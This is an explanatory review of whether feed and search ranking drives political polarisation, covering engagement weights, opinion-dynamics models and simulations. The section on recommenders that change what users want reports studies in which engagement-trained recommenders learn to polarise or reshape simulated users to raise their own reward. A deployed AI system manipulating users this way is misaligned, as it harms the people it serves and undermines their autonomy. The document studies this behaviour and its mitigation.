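# Recommender systems, search engines and opinion polarisation: mechanisms, measurement and the effect of opposing views

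## What polarisation means and how feeds and search engines choose what people see

Recommender systems are programs that select and order items for each user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or the films on Netflix's front page. Search engines select and order results for a query. These programs shape much of what people read and watch about politics. Amazon put the first widely known large recommender online in the late 1990s, but social media companies made such algorithms central to their platforms only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Critics have blamed these algorithms ever since for dividing citizens.

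Researchers have studied whether this curation changes political attitudes, and in particular whether people who see more opposing views become more moderate or less hostile, stay the same, or become more extreme or more hostile. The answer depends partly on the definition of polarisation, because the word covers several changes that need not happen together.

### Kinds of polarisation

Issue polarisation, sometimes called ideological polarisation, means that opinions on a question move apart, towards the two ends of the scale. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing party or camp relative to one's own, whatever people think about policy. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) defines it as hostility toward opposing political parties. Affective polarisation is often measured with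 a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly people feel towards a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Partisan sorting means that opinions line up with party, so a person's party predicts their views better. In a one-directional shift, everyone's opinions move the same way, for example towards the right.

An example with four voters shows that each change can occur alone. Two belong to a Blue party and two to a Red party, and a pollster asks them about a new wind farm on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). At the start, each party has one mild opponent and one mild supporter. Each voter's warmth towards their own party stays at 70 degrees, while their warmth towards the other party starts at 50.

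| | Blue voters | Red voters | Warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 50 |
| Issue polarisation only | −3, +3 | −3, +3 | 50 |
| Affective polarisation only | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 20 |
| Partisan sorting only | −1, −1 | +1, +1 | 50 |
| One-directional shift only | 0, +2 | 0, +2 | 50 |

Under sorting, the electorate still contains two mild opponents and two mild supporters, but the opponents and supporters are now in different parties because voters changed either their minds or their party. Under the one-directional shift, the average rises from 0 to 1, while the gap between the voters stays at two points.

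Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a real counterpart to the last row, an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X (formerly Twitter) in which switching on the platform's algorithmic feed made political opinions more conservative. This finding concerns the direction of change, and opinions can move to the right on average while the distance between left-wing and right-wing users grows, shrinks or stays the same.

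### How a feed is built

The simplest feed is chronological. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without any prediction, and researchers use it as the comparison for algorithmic ranking. Narayanan argues that it is still an algorithm, and it is not neutral, because accounts that already have a large following keep their advantage. It also works badly when there are too many posts to read. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced ranking, users missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, so the order of posts affects what people see even when they chose every account in the feed.

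Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders content by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching. X published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how that version worked.

For each request, the system first collects roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user follows and the rest from elsewhere on the platform, and a small statistical model narrows them down. A larger neural network then uses several thousand features of the reader, the author, the post and past behaviour to estimate how likely the reader is to reply, retweet, like, watch the video, or give negative feedback such as "not interested". Narayanan writes in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nearly all such predictions are based on how similar users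 responded to similar posts, and that users count as similar mainly when they have engaged with the same things. The predictions are poor for any single post, and on most platforms people engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, but the predictions are good enough in aggregate to matter.

The third step is scoring. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds up the results. Finally, it sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.

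A toy version of the score with three actions looks like this:

score = (click weight × P(click)) + (reply weight × P(reply)) + (share weight × P(share))

P(click) is the predicted probability that this reader will click, and the other probabilities are defined the same way. For example, a feed might have two posts to rank for a keen cyclist who votes Blue. One is a friend's album from a cycling trip, with predicted probabilities of 0.30 for a click, 0.01 for a reply and 0.05 for a share. The other is a Red politician's jibe at cyclists, with 0.10, 0.08 and 0.01. If every weight is 1, the album ranks first, with a score of 0.36 against 0.19 for the jibe. If the company raises the reply weight to 10, the album scores 0.45 and the jibe 0.91. The jibe ranks first once the reply weight passes about 3.4. The formula does not include the reader's reason for replying, which in this case is anger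 at the jibe.

The weights apply to predictions about one reader, not to running totals of likes or reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a JOPR blog post on the code that X released in August 2026, stresses this to correct the popular belief that one report "cancels" hundreds of likes.

The weights used in practice have been very uneven. Li and Gao report that X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. In the figures X published in August 2026, the weight for a reply was 5.0. Companies adjust their weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Twitter had already revised its published file by the time that article appeared.

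Facebook's history shows how hard it is to steer a feed with these few controls. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum intended to favour friends and family over media and brands. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook's staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. It kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this probably helped posts that provoke comments, as divisive posts reliably do, but Facebook has released no data that would confirm it.

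For X there is more direct evidence that people reply to what they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American users about their basic values and recorded their feeds through a browser extension in the autumn of 2024. People liked and reposted material that matched their stated values, but the match for replies was close to zero among Republicans and slightly negative among Democrats. If the ranking system learns from those replies, it will show more such posts, which will attract more replies. Epstein and colleagues say that this loop still needs a causal test, and their engagement data are sparse (961 events from 149 people, with replies a small fraction). Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper by reporting that users engage more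 with content they disagree with, which is not true of likes or reposts.

In a comment quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts designed to anger. X had since raised the value of predicted replies to friends' posts, which Bier estimated had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

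Replies are harder to interpret than this suggests. Li and Gao class them as slow, thoughtful engagement, in contrast to one-click likes and retweets. In their data on the 2024 US election, among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 46 per cent of the engagement with posts linking to credible sources and 33 per cent for those linking to low-credibility ones. Weighting replies heavily might therefore favour both credible sources and quarrels, since people can also reply angrily to a sound newspaper article.

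The choice of weights reflects an older distinction between revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe engagement-based ranking as a bet on revealed preferences. Companies rely on revealed preferences largely because they have far more data on clicks than survey answers.

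### How a search engine differs

A feed shows items without the user asking for anything, whereas a search engine responds to a query. It looks up matching pages in an index built in advance and ranks them by signs of relevance and quality, such as how many other sites link to them. It may also use the user's location, language or past searches. Because the query limits which results make sense, a search company has much less freedom over what to show than a company that fills a feed.

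A user's opinion can also affect search results through the wording of the query. Someone who types "wind farm bird deaths" will get different pages from someone who types "wind farm benefits", even if the search engine treats both users identically.

The company still has a strong influence over the order of results. People read a results page from the top and click mostly on the first few links, partly because the best answers tend to be there and partly because they trust the ranking. Few people read a page in tenth place, even though it is available to everyone. Position also affects what people engage with in feeds, which complicates the engineers' work. When a user engages with the first post on the screen, the system has to separate the user's liking for the post from the advantage of its position.

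### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the two authors most responsible for public worry about personal filtering. In *Republic.com* (2001) he took up the idea of the "Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader designs to suit their own tastes. He argued that democracy needs citizens to come across things they did not choose and to share some experiences with people unlike themselves, and that perfect personal filtering would remove both.

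Sunstein also drew on social psychology to argue that discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. Members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their positions to keep the good opinion of the others, so the group ends up more extreme than its average member was at the start. In an experiment in Colorado in 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had small groups from liberal Boulder and from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After talking face to face, with no algorithm involved, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

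Eli Pariser, an internet activist, blamed the software instead. *The Filter Bubble* (2011) opens with Google's decision in 2009 to personalise search results for everyone, and describes how conservative friends disappeared from Pariser's Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from progressive ones. People who buy a partisan newspaper know its slant, but in Pariser's account, users of a personalised feed did not choose their filter, cannot see it, and share it with no one else.

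"Filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "selective exposure" mean different things, though writers often treat them as synonyms. A filter bubble forms when algorithmic personalisation narrows what a person sees. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views they agree with, whether because of algorithms, their own choices or their contacts. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose sources that agree with them. For example, someone who follows only Blue politicians on a purely chronological feed is in an echo chamber because of selective exposure, but is not in a filter bubble.

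The distinction matters for remedies because changing the ranking can undo only the ranking's own effects. It is also why researchers compare algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which already reflect the user's choice of accounts. Milli and colleagues warn that this comparison is imperfect. If an algorithm picks out the angrier posts from the accounts a person follows, that person might have picked them too if they could choose post by post.

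The cyclist's feed suggests that engagement-based ranking can either isolate people or surround them with provocation, depending partly on how it weights different kinds of engagement. In the usual account, as Piccardi and colleagues outline it, users engage with like-minded content, the system supplies more of it, and the feed narrows. That account fits likes. If replies dominate the score and people reply to their opponents, the same ranking system will show them more content from the other side, in its most irritating form.

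### From ranking to attitudes

For an algorithm to polarise people, its ranking must change what appears on their screens (exposure), they must read, watch or click on it (consumption), and what they take in must change their opinions or feelings (attitude).

The effect can fade at every step. Suppose a new ranking shows ten more opposing posts a day to someone who opens one post in twenty. That person reads one extra article every two days, on top of whatever they hear from television, family and colleagues. A large change in exposure may therefore change attitudes very little, and evidence about what people see or open is not evidence about what they think. Attitudes also affect the ranking, because they influence what people click and those clicks train the ranking. Politicians and publishers, in turn, learn what ranks highly. In search, the process starts with the user's query.

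There are two rival expectations about the final link, the effect of opposing views on opinion. The first is that opposing views moderate readers, who learn that the other side has reasons, find its members less extreme than they had supposed, and lose some confidence in their own position. Much of the case against filter bubbles assumes this. The second is that opposing views provoke readers. People read counter-attitudinal content (content that argues against their view or comes from a source opposed to it) in order to refute it. They may take it as an attack on their group and end up more convinced than before. Researchers call this move away from the message a backfire effect.

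Piccardi and colleagues note that polarisation fell in one field experiment that gave people more content from the opposing party and rose in another. They suspect that the kind of content matters more than which side it comes from, so a feed that promotes genuine dialogue should polarise people less than one that promotes demagoguery. Opposing content could also have both effects on the same person. A Blue voter who reads a good Red argument about wind farms, followed by forty insulting replies to it, could move closer to the Red position but feel colder towards the people who hold it.

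## Mathematical and simulated models of how curation changes opinion

Models of opinion dynamics represent each person's opinion as a number, with a rule for how it changes when the person encounters another view. A researcher chooses the rule and who sees whose views, then runs the model for hundreds or thousands of steps. The outcome shows what would happen if people behaved this way, but it can't establish whether they do. How closely the rule matches real behaviour matters a great deal, because a small change to the rule can reverse the predicted effect of a personalised feed.

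### Averaging leads to consensus

The American statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard starting point in 1974. At every step, each person adopts a weighted average of all current opinions, including their own:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1·x_1(t) + w_i2·x_2(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

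When each person's new opinion is an average of existing opinions, it must lie within their range, so neither the keenest supporter of a wind farm nor its fiercest opponent can become more extreme. As long as influence can pass between any two people, directly or through others, and everyone gives some weight to their own current view, the range shrinks until everyone agrees.

Personalisation only slows this convergence. If a Blue voter at −1 and a Red voter at +1 each give the other a weight of 10 per cent, the gap between them falls from 2 to 1.6 after one step and to about 0.2 after ten. If a feed hides most of what the other person writes, so that the weight drops to 1 per cent, the gap is still about 1.6 after ten steps. Cutting off all contact would stop the gap from closing but would not widen it.

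Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved more generally that repeated averaging never increases total disagreement between connected people, however strong the network's homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. Many writers had treated homophily as a sufficient cause of polarisation. They measured disagreement by adding up the squared differences in opinion between connected people, each multiplied by the strength of the connection. The proof depends on this measure, as Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge. If the sum includes all pairs of people, connected or not, averaging can raise it for a while, for example when one stubborn extremist pulls half of a moderate population outwards.

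Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen made the model more realistic in 1990 by letting people permanently keep part of their initial opinion. This explains why disagreement lasts, but the model needs another assumption to explain why it would grow.

### Ignoring distant views

Bounded confidence models assume that people disregard views too far from their own. In the model that Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000, two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than a fixed threshold, both move part of the way towards each other; otherwise neither changes. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's 2002 model, everyone simultaneously adopts the average of all opinions within the threshold of their own.

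Both versions split the population into clusters that agree internally and no longer influence one another. If opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 usually leaves one cluster in Deffuant's model, and a threshold of 0.2 leaves about two large ones. Because people only move towards others' opinions, bounded confidence produces lasting division without anyone becoming more extreme than the most extreme person at the start.

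In some models, exposure to diverse views brings opinions closer together. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, simulated 200 people who move around a map, influence those nearby, and spend part of their attention online. When they met only their neighbours and hardly moved, about seven clusters of opinion survived. When they gave 20 to 30 per cent of their attention to an online network that connected people regardless of opinion, only three or four survived. A feed that favoured similar views kept the clusters separate, and people in each cluster saw almost no disagreement online.

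### Favouring congenial evidence

Dandekar and colleagues added biased assimilation, the habit of accepting agreeable evidence readily while picking holes in the rest. Let x be a person's support for a position, from 0 to 1, and let s be the average support among the sources around them. Then

x(t+1) = (w·x + x^b·s) / (w + x^b·s + (1 − x)^b·(1 − s))

where w is the weight on the person's own opinion, b is the strength of the bias, and x on the right-hand side is the current opinion. The person multiplies support for the position by x^b and opposition to it by (1 − x)^b, so a supporter counts favourable views more heavily. With b = 0 the formula reduces to DeGroot's averaging.

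When w = 1, someone at 0.7 who reads balanced coverage (s = 0.5) moves to 0.60 without bias, stays at 0.70 with b = 1, and moves to 0.73 with b = 2. If b is above 1, repeatedly reading this coverage eventually moves them to 1, while someone who starts at 0.3 ends at 0.

The feed matters more for people with moderate bias. Dandekar and colleagues analysed two groups of equal size, one starting above 0.5 and the other equally far below it, with links h times as dense within groups as between them. If the bias parameter b is 1 or more, the groups move to opposite extremes at any h above 1. If b is below 2/(h + 1), they reach consensus. Between these values, they settle into a lasting disagreement, which may be wider or narrower than the initial one. For a population with b = 0.3, raising h from 4 to 9 lowers the threshold for consensus from 0.4 to 0.2, so the groups permanently disagree instead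 of reaching consensus. A recommender that connected people more with their own group could have this effect, but it would not push people with this level of bias to the extremes.

The same paper compares three simplified recommendation rules in a bookshop that sells red and blue books, where the share of a person's books that are red represents their opinion. Each rule follows chains of ownership from a customer to a book they own, to another owner of that book, to another book that person owns. The first rule follows one such chain at random and recommends the book at the end. The second picks one of the customer's books at random and recommends the book that most often shares an owner with it. The third follows a great many chains from the customer and recommends the book they reach most often. Dandekar and colleagues call a rule polarising if, for a customer with mostly red books, the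 probability that an accepted recommendation is red exceeds the share of the customer's books that are already red.

The third rule polarises even customers who accept red and blue books equally readily. If 60 per cent of someone's books are red, the top-scoring book is practically certain to be red, so the share of red books keeps growing. Under the second rule, the recommendation is red only about 60 per cent of the time, so the share stays about the same. But if the customer is biased and accepts red books with probability 0.6 and blue ones with probability 0.4, about 69 per cent of accepted books are red, and the share grows. The first rule, like the second, polarises only biased customers. A feed that always puts the highest score on top is more like the third rule than the other two, although the proof concerns what people acquire and applies to what they think only by assumption.

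### Recoiling from opposing views

Some models go further and let people move away from views they find too distant. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, put attraction and repulsion into one formula:

change in opinion = α · (1 − γ·d) · (other opinion − own opinion)

The distance between the two opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is d, α is the persuasiveness of the message, and γ is the rate at which distance weakens it. With γ = 0, people always move the same fraction of the way. With γ between 0 and 1, they still move toward distant views, but by a smaller fraction. With γ above 1, the bracketed term turns negative once d exceeds 1/γ, and people move away from the message.

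In models with repulsion, contact with opponents makes people more extreme, whereas the usual worry about filter bubbles is that contact with allies does so. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, trace that worry to Sunstein's argument that like-minded people make one another more extreme. Modellers call this reinforcement, and it differs from averaging because two people with the same opinion can both become more extreme.

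In a 2015 paper, *Will the Personalization of Online Social Networks Foster Opinion Polarization?*, Michael Mäs and Lukas Bischofberger modelled the same kind of personalised network under two assumptions about how people influence each other. More personalisation increased polarisation when like-minded people reinforced each other's views, but reduced it when people rejected the views of those who differed from them, because personalisation kept opponents apart.

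In a simple model, a feed can make a user's opinion more extreme by showing items somewhat stronger than the user's own view. Let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and suppose the user moves 10 per cent of the way towards each item shown. Items exactly at x leave the opinion unchanged. If the items are at 1.5x, each is 0.5x further from neutral than the user, so the opinion grows by 5 per cent per item and doubles after about 14 items.

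Now replace a share p of the items with opposing ones at −x. Each of these is 2x away, so moving 10 per cent of the way towards it reduces x by 20 per cent. Average growth per step is

(1 − p) · 5% − p · 20% = 5% − 25%·p

which is zero at p = 0.2. One opposing item in five is enough to stop the drift. If the user recoils from opposing items by the same fraction, each one adds 20 per cent, and average growth becomes

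(1 − p) · 5% + p · 20% = 5% + 15%·p

| Share of opposing items | Growth if they attract | Growth if they repel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 8% |
| 0.4 | −5% | 11% |

At p = 0.2, the repelled user's opinion doubles in nine steps. If a company removed the opposing items, it would radicalise the other user and slow the repelled user's radicalisation.

People may also react in both ways at different times. If a user recoils from a fraction q of opposing items and moves towards the rest, growth is 5% + (40q − 25)%·p. Adding opposing items then increases growth only if q is above 0.625. This threshold is higher than one half because each opposing item replaces one that would have pulled the user outwards. The example sets no limit on how extreme opinions can become and treats every item as equally persuasive, so its percentages illustrate the logic and are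 not estimates of real effects.

Full simulations give similar results. Keijzer and colleagues gave 50 simulated people random opinions and let each hear only from those closest to them. When people heard from only a few others, how easily they recoiled from disagreement made little difference, unless even slight disagreement made them recoil. When they could hear from about 80 per cent of the population, everyone converged if only very large disagreements caused recoil, but the population split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale if smaller ones did.

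Araújo's 2026 model compares feed designs when people can be repelled by distant views. Opinions run from −1 to +1. People move towards views less than 0.3 away, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from those further off. With 60 per cent of attention online, a neutral feed that ignored opinions drove almost everyone to one end or the other, with a variance of 0.98 out of a possible 1. A feed that favoured controversy, showing people content about 0.8 away from their own view, produced a variance of 0.89. A feed that favoured similar views produced the lowest variance, 0.66.

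The ranking follows from how much of the other side each feed shows. Once two camps have formed at +y and −y, they separate at a speed proportional to y times the share of the feed that comes from the opposite camp. With the camps at ±0.6, that share is 50 per cent for the neutral feed, over 99 per cent for the controversial one and under 1 per cent for the similar one. The controversial feed therefore separates people fastest at first, but it slows down near the ends of the scale, where opponents are further apart than the level of disagreement it favours. In this model the similar feed also brings the camps to the ends, but it takes about 400 times as long as the neutral one. Araújo describes the similar feed's protection as a delay and states that none of the model's parameters come from data.

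The results of these models depend on how far apart opinions must be before people recoil from an opposing view, and Keijzer and colleagues tried to measure that distance. In 2020 they recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics, asked for their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals, and showed them short arguments for or against. Readers tended to move towards the argument, by no more than about a fifth of the distance between their opinion and the argument's, and this effect weakened as the distance grew. The researchers estimated that readers would begin to move away from the argument when the distance reached about 80 per cent of the length of the scale, but the evidence that they moved away at all was weak. When the researchers ran their simulation 10,000 times with these estimates, larger bubbles reliably produced less polarisation.

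Araújo's threshold of 0.9 is 45 per cent of the length of that model's scale, while the Dutch estimate would correspond to a threshold of about 1.6. In Araújo's checks, the gap between the controversial and the similar feed had already shrunk to within random variation at a threshold of 1.3. If the Dutch figure is roughly right, the reversal would need people far more easily repelled by disagreement than those Keijzer and colleagues found.

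The Dutch figure is not robust. In a second study, 272 people read posts that participants in the first had written, and their opinions changed no more than those of people who had read nothing. The simulation used only the first study's estimates, which came from texts the researchers had composed. The researchers also avoided very divisive topics such as immigration or abortion, on which people may recoil sooner. In the fitted model, strongly right-wing readers moved away from arguments phrased in terms of harm and fairness, however close the argument was to their own view, though this effect had faded a week later. Still, this is one of the few studies in the field that measure the influence rule on people and then use it in a model. Experiments elsewhere disagree about whether repulsion occurs, and the longitudinal study that Araújo cites as evidence for it concerns teenagers' taste in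 clothes.

### Feedback between user and recommender

The feeds described so far follow a fixed rule, whereas a working recommender learns from clicks. Wilbert Samuel Rossi, Jan Willem Polderman and Paolo Frasca modelled a recommender that does this in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2021). In their model, one user visits a news aggregator whose articles are either for or against a proposal. After each article, the user's new opinion is a mixture of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the article's position. The user is more likely to click on articles they agree with. The aggregator usually offers articles from the side with the higher click rate so far, and occasionally offers one from the other side.

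In a model by Rossi and colleagues, a user who mildly supports a position clicks slightly more often on favourable articles, so the news aggregator offers more of them. These articles strengthen the user's support, which raises the click rate further. The researchers found that personalised recommendations favoured more extreme opinions, and that this effect grew with the recommender's success at winning clicks. More random recommendations reduced both the effect and the recommender's success. The user's attachment to their initial opinion limits how far their opinion can drift.

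The model has only two kinds of article, one at each end of the scale, so every favourable article is more extreme than the mild supporter who reads it, like the items at 1.5x in the worked example. If the articles were moderate, they would move readers towards the extremes much less.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extended the loop to many connected users and several topics. They treat the design of a recommender as a problem of choosing weights, as with the weights on likes and replies, but here engagement competes with penalties for polarisation, for moving users away from where their opinions would otherwise settle, and for overexposing them. If the weights are the same for everyone, and leaving aside a term for mismatched recommendations, the problem is well behaved when

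polarisation penalty + drift penalty > (engagement weight)² / (4 × exposure penalty)

The engagement weight is squared, so doubling it requires four times the combined penalty on polarisation and drift. If the penalty is smaller than required, the guarantee no longer holds. Mariano and Frasca construct examples in which the mathematically best policy lets opinions grow without limit, and others in which no best policy exists. They identify a risk in a class of objectives but do not estimate any real platform's weights.

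Personalised recommendation may also increase polarisation when users are rational. In the agent-based simulations of *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, it slightly raised issue polarisation even among agents that revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for weighing evidence rationally. Giving the agents a preference for novelty did not significantly reduce the increase.

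Writers and video-makers also respond to the ranking, which creates a second feedback loop. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) model this in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*. In their model, creators drift towards the opinions of the audience the recommender sends them, while users influence one another through their social network. A recommender that only maximised the match between users and content caused creators to form clusters of opinion. When recommendations were also based partly on what a user's contacts think, including more distant contacts led to fewer clusters but less satisfied users. The study measured how sharply opinions separate into groups, which can increase without anyone becoming more extreme.

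### Recommending people

Platforms also suggest whom to follow, which changes the network itself. *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization* (2020), by Uthsav Chitra and Christopher Musco, models this effect. Its simulated users follow Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, in which each user remains attached to an initial opinion throughout. An administrator strengthens or weakens ties, within a limit, to minimise disagreement between connected users, on the assumption that people enjoy a platform more when they see less disagreement. On networks taken from Reddit and Twitter, fairly small changes to the ties raised polarisation considerably.

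An example with two people shows why. Their initial opinions are −1 and +1, and each gives the other's view as much weight as their own initial one. They settle at −0.33 and +0.33, a gap of 0.67. If the administrator cuts the weight of the tie to a tenth, they settle at −0.83 and +0.83, a gap of 1.67. The gap can never exceed the original 2 in this model, because the administrator only weakens a moderating influence on opinions the two people already held. Chitra and Musco took the networks from real data but assumed the rule by which people influence each other.

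Fernando Santos, Yphtach Lelkes and Simon Levin showed in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (2021) that an algorithm can polarise opinions without any information about them. In their model, the recommender connects people who have many contacts in common, as "people you may know" features do. This produces tightly knit groups whose opinions grow apart, even though nobody set out to avoid disagreement. When some people moved closer to the other side after contact with it and others moved further away, connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions overall.

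The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which people influence their contacts while also forming and dropping ties. Polarisation emerges when people influence each other slowly and the ratio of tie formation to tie breaking is high. Slow influence hinders a general consensus, while the high ratio limits contact with dissimilar views and splits the network into two nearly separate groups, with opinions converging within each.

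Petter Törnberg argues in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that digital media align people's views with their party by connecting them beyond their local area. In his model, each person has a fixed party and several traits that can change, such as opinions and tastes. People interact more readily the more they have in common, and each interaction makes them more alike. If they interact only locally, each neighbourhood settles on its own mixture of traits, and party predicts little. For example, Blue voters in a fishing town share some views with their Red neighbours that Blue voters elsewhere reject. As more interactions take place outside the neighbourhood, people copy similar people from all over the country, and one trait after another lines up with party.

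Partisan sorting increases in Törnberg's model, even though no one is repelled by opposing views and no opinion becomes more extreme. The simulation does not measure feelings towards the other side, and Törnberg relies on other research to link sorting to dislike. If this mechanism operates, people become divided because they leave their local bubbles, and a recommender that shows them more of the wider world could increase that division.

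### Recommenders that change what users want

In Rossi's model, the recommender selects items to get the next click, and opinions drift as a side effect. When engineers instead train a recommender to maximise engagement over a long period, the most rewarding strategy can include changing the user.

Suppose a reader clicks on 30 per cent of varied posts and 20 per cent of partisan ones, but after seeing ten partisan posts becomes a keen partisan and clicks on 50 per cent of them. A system trained to maximise the next click shows varied posts and collects about 30 clicks from 100 posts. A system trained to maximise total clicks can show only partisan posts and collect about 47, two from the first ten posts and 45 from the other 90. It can learn this policy without representing politics or persuasion, because training rewards whatever sequence of posts produces the most clicks.

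Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise reward over many steps. In their simulation of political recommendations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users early on, so that its later recommendations succeeded more reliably.

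David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that the training process can also give recommenders an incentive to change their users, even when they are designed to be short-sighted. An outer procedure repeatedly compared the recommenders and copied the best performers, which favoured those that had changed their users in ways that raised their own scores. Moving the recommenders between groups of users during training reduced the problem, because a recommender no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

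In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is released. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict these changes, then compared the predictions with a benchmark, such as how preferences would develop without the recommender's interference. In simulation, recommenders penalised for departing from the benchmark avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The choice of benchmark is a value judgement, since people's tastes change all the time and not every change a recommender causes is harmful.

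All three groups worked with simulated users whose susceptibility they had written into the program. Their experiments show that training can find and exploit such a weakness where it exists, but not how large it is in people. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that recommenders based on reinforcement learning remain largely experimental and are not yet widely deployed. Krueger's result makes this less reassuring, because a company that chooses among short-sighted ranking systems by comparing weeks of user activity is running a similar outer procedure. A system could also make users predictable without making them partisan, for example by steering them towards an endless appetite for cycling videos.

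### Simulations with language models

Models that represent opinions as numbers treat a courteous argument and an insult as identical if they express the same position. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to overcome this by having large language models play the users. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms* (2023), Törnberg and colleagues based such users on respondents to a US election survey and compared three feeds. The feed that promoted posts liked by people on the opposing side produced more constructive conversation across party lines than the other two. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Törnberg reported that echo chambers and the amplification of polarised voices emerged on a simulated platform where users could only post, repost and follow. Six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed,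 brought modest improvements at best.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) reports a more controlled comparison of three simulated networks: one without recommendations, one that added new contacts, and one that showed posts to extra people. In each simulation, 100 users discussed remote work for 200 steps. At each step, one user wrote a post, and each recipient's language model read it and reported a new position on an 11-point scale from −1 to +1.

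Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, ended at 0.64 without recommendations. Both kinds of recommendation raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, partly because people with recommendations read more. When the researchers stopped each simulation at the same total number of posts read, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, which is small compared with the typical variation between runs of about 0.15. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes left opinions less polarised than moderate numbers did, possibly because they brought more opponents into contact.

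The simulated users responded to tone. When a post ended with a dismissive remark about anyone who disagreed, the share of opposing readers who moved towards its author fell from 53 to 27 per cent. The simulated users also behaved in ways that nobody had specified. After reading a post from the other side, they moved further towards their own side in 27 per cent of cases with a DeepSeek model, 31 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini and 40 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Even a more moderate post from their own side made them more extreme in about one case in five. Two of the three models also drifted slightly in one direction whatever they read, DeepSeek towards the negative end of the scale and GPT-4.1-mini towards the positive.

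Like γ in the formula of Keijzer and colleagues, these rates determine whether contact with opponents moderates or polarises opinions. The researchers in the Dutch study estimated γ from people's answers, though the estimate was shaky. In this simulation, the rates come from the language model the researchers used and are not based on measurements of human readers.

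## How attitude change is measured and why small effects are hard to detect

Experiments can show how real readers respond to opposing views, but researchers have to infer attitudes from survey answers because they cannot observe them directly, as they can clicks. These answers vary for reasons unrelated to what people have read, and the changes researchers look for are often smaller than this variation.

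### Survey questions about issues and parties

To measure opinion on a policy, researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with several statements about it, such as "Wind farms spoil the countryside". They code the answers so that a high number always means the same side, then average them into one score. Averaging cancels some of the random variation in single answers, but when the score covers several issues, it can also hide strong views and changes on individual issues. Someone who is strongly left-wing on taxes and strongly right-wing on immigration gets the same middling score as someone with no firm view on either. If a feed changes opinions only on wind farms, an average over ten issues will show a tenth of the change.

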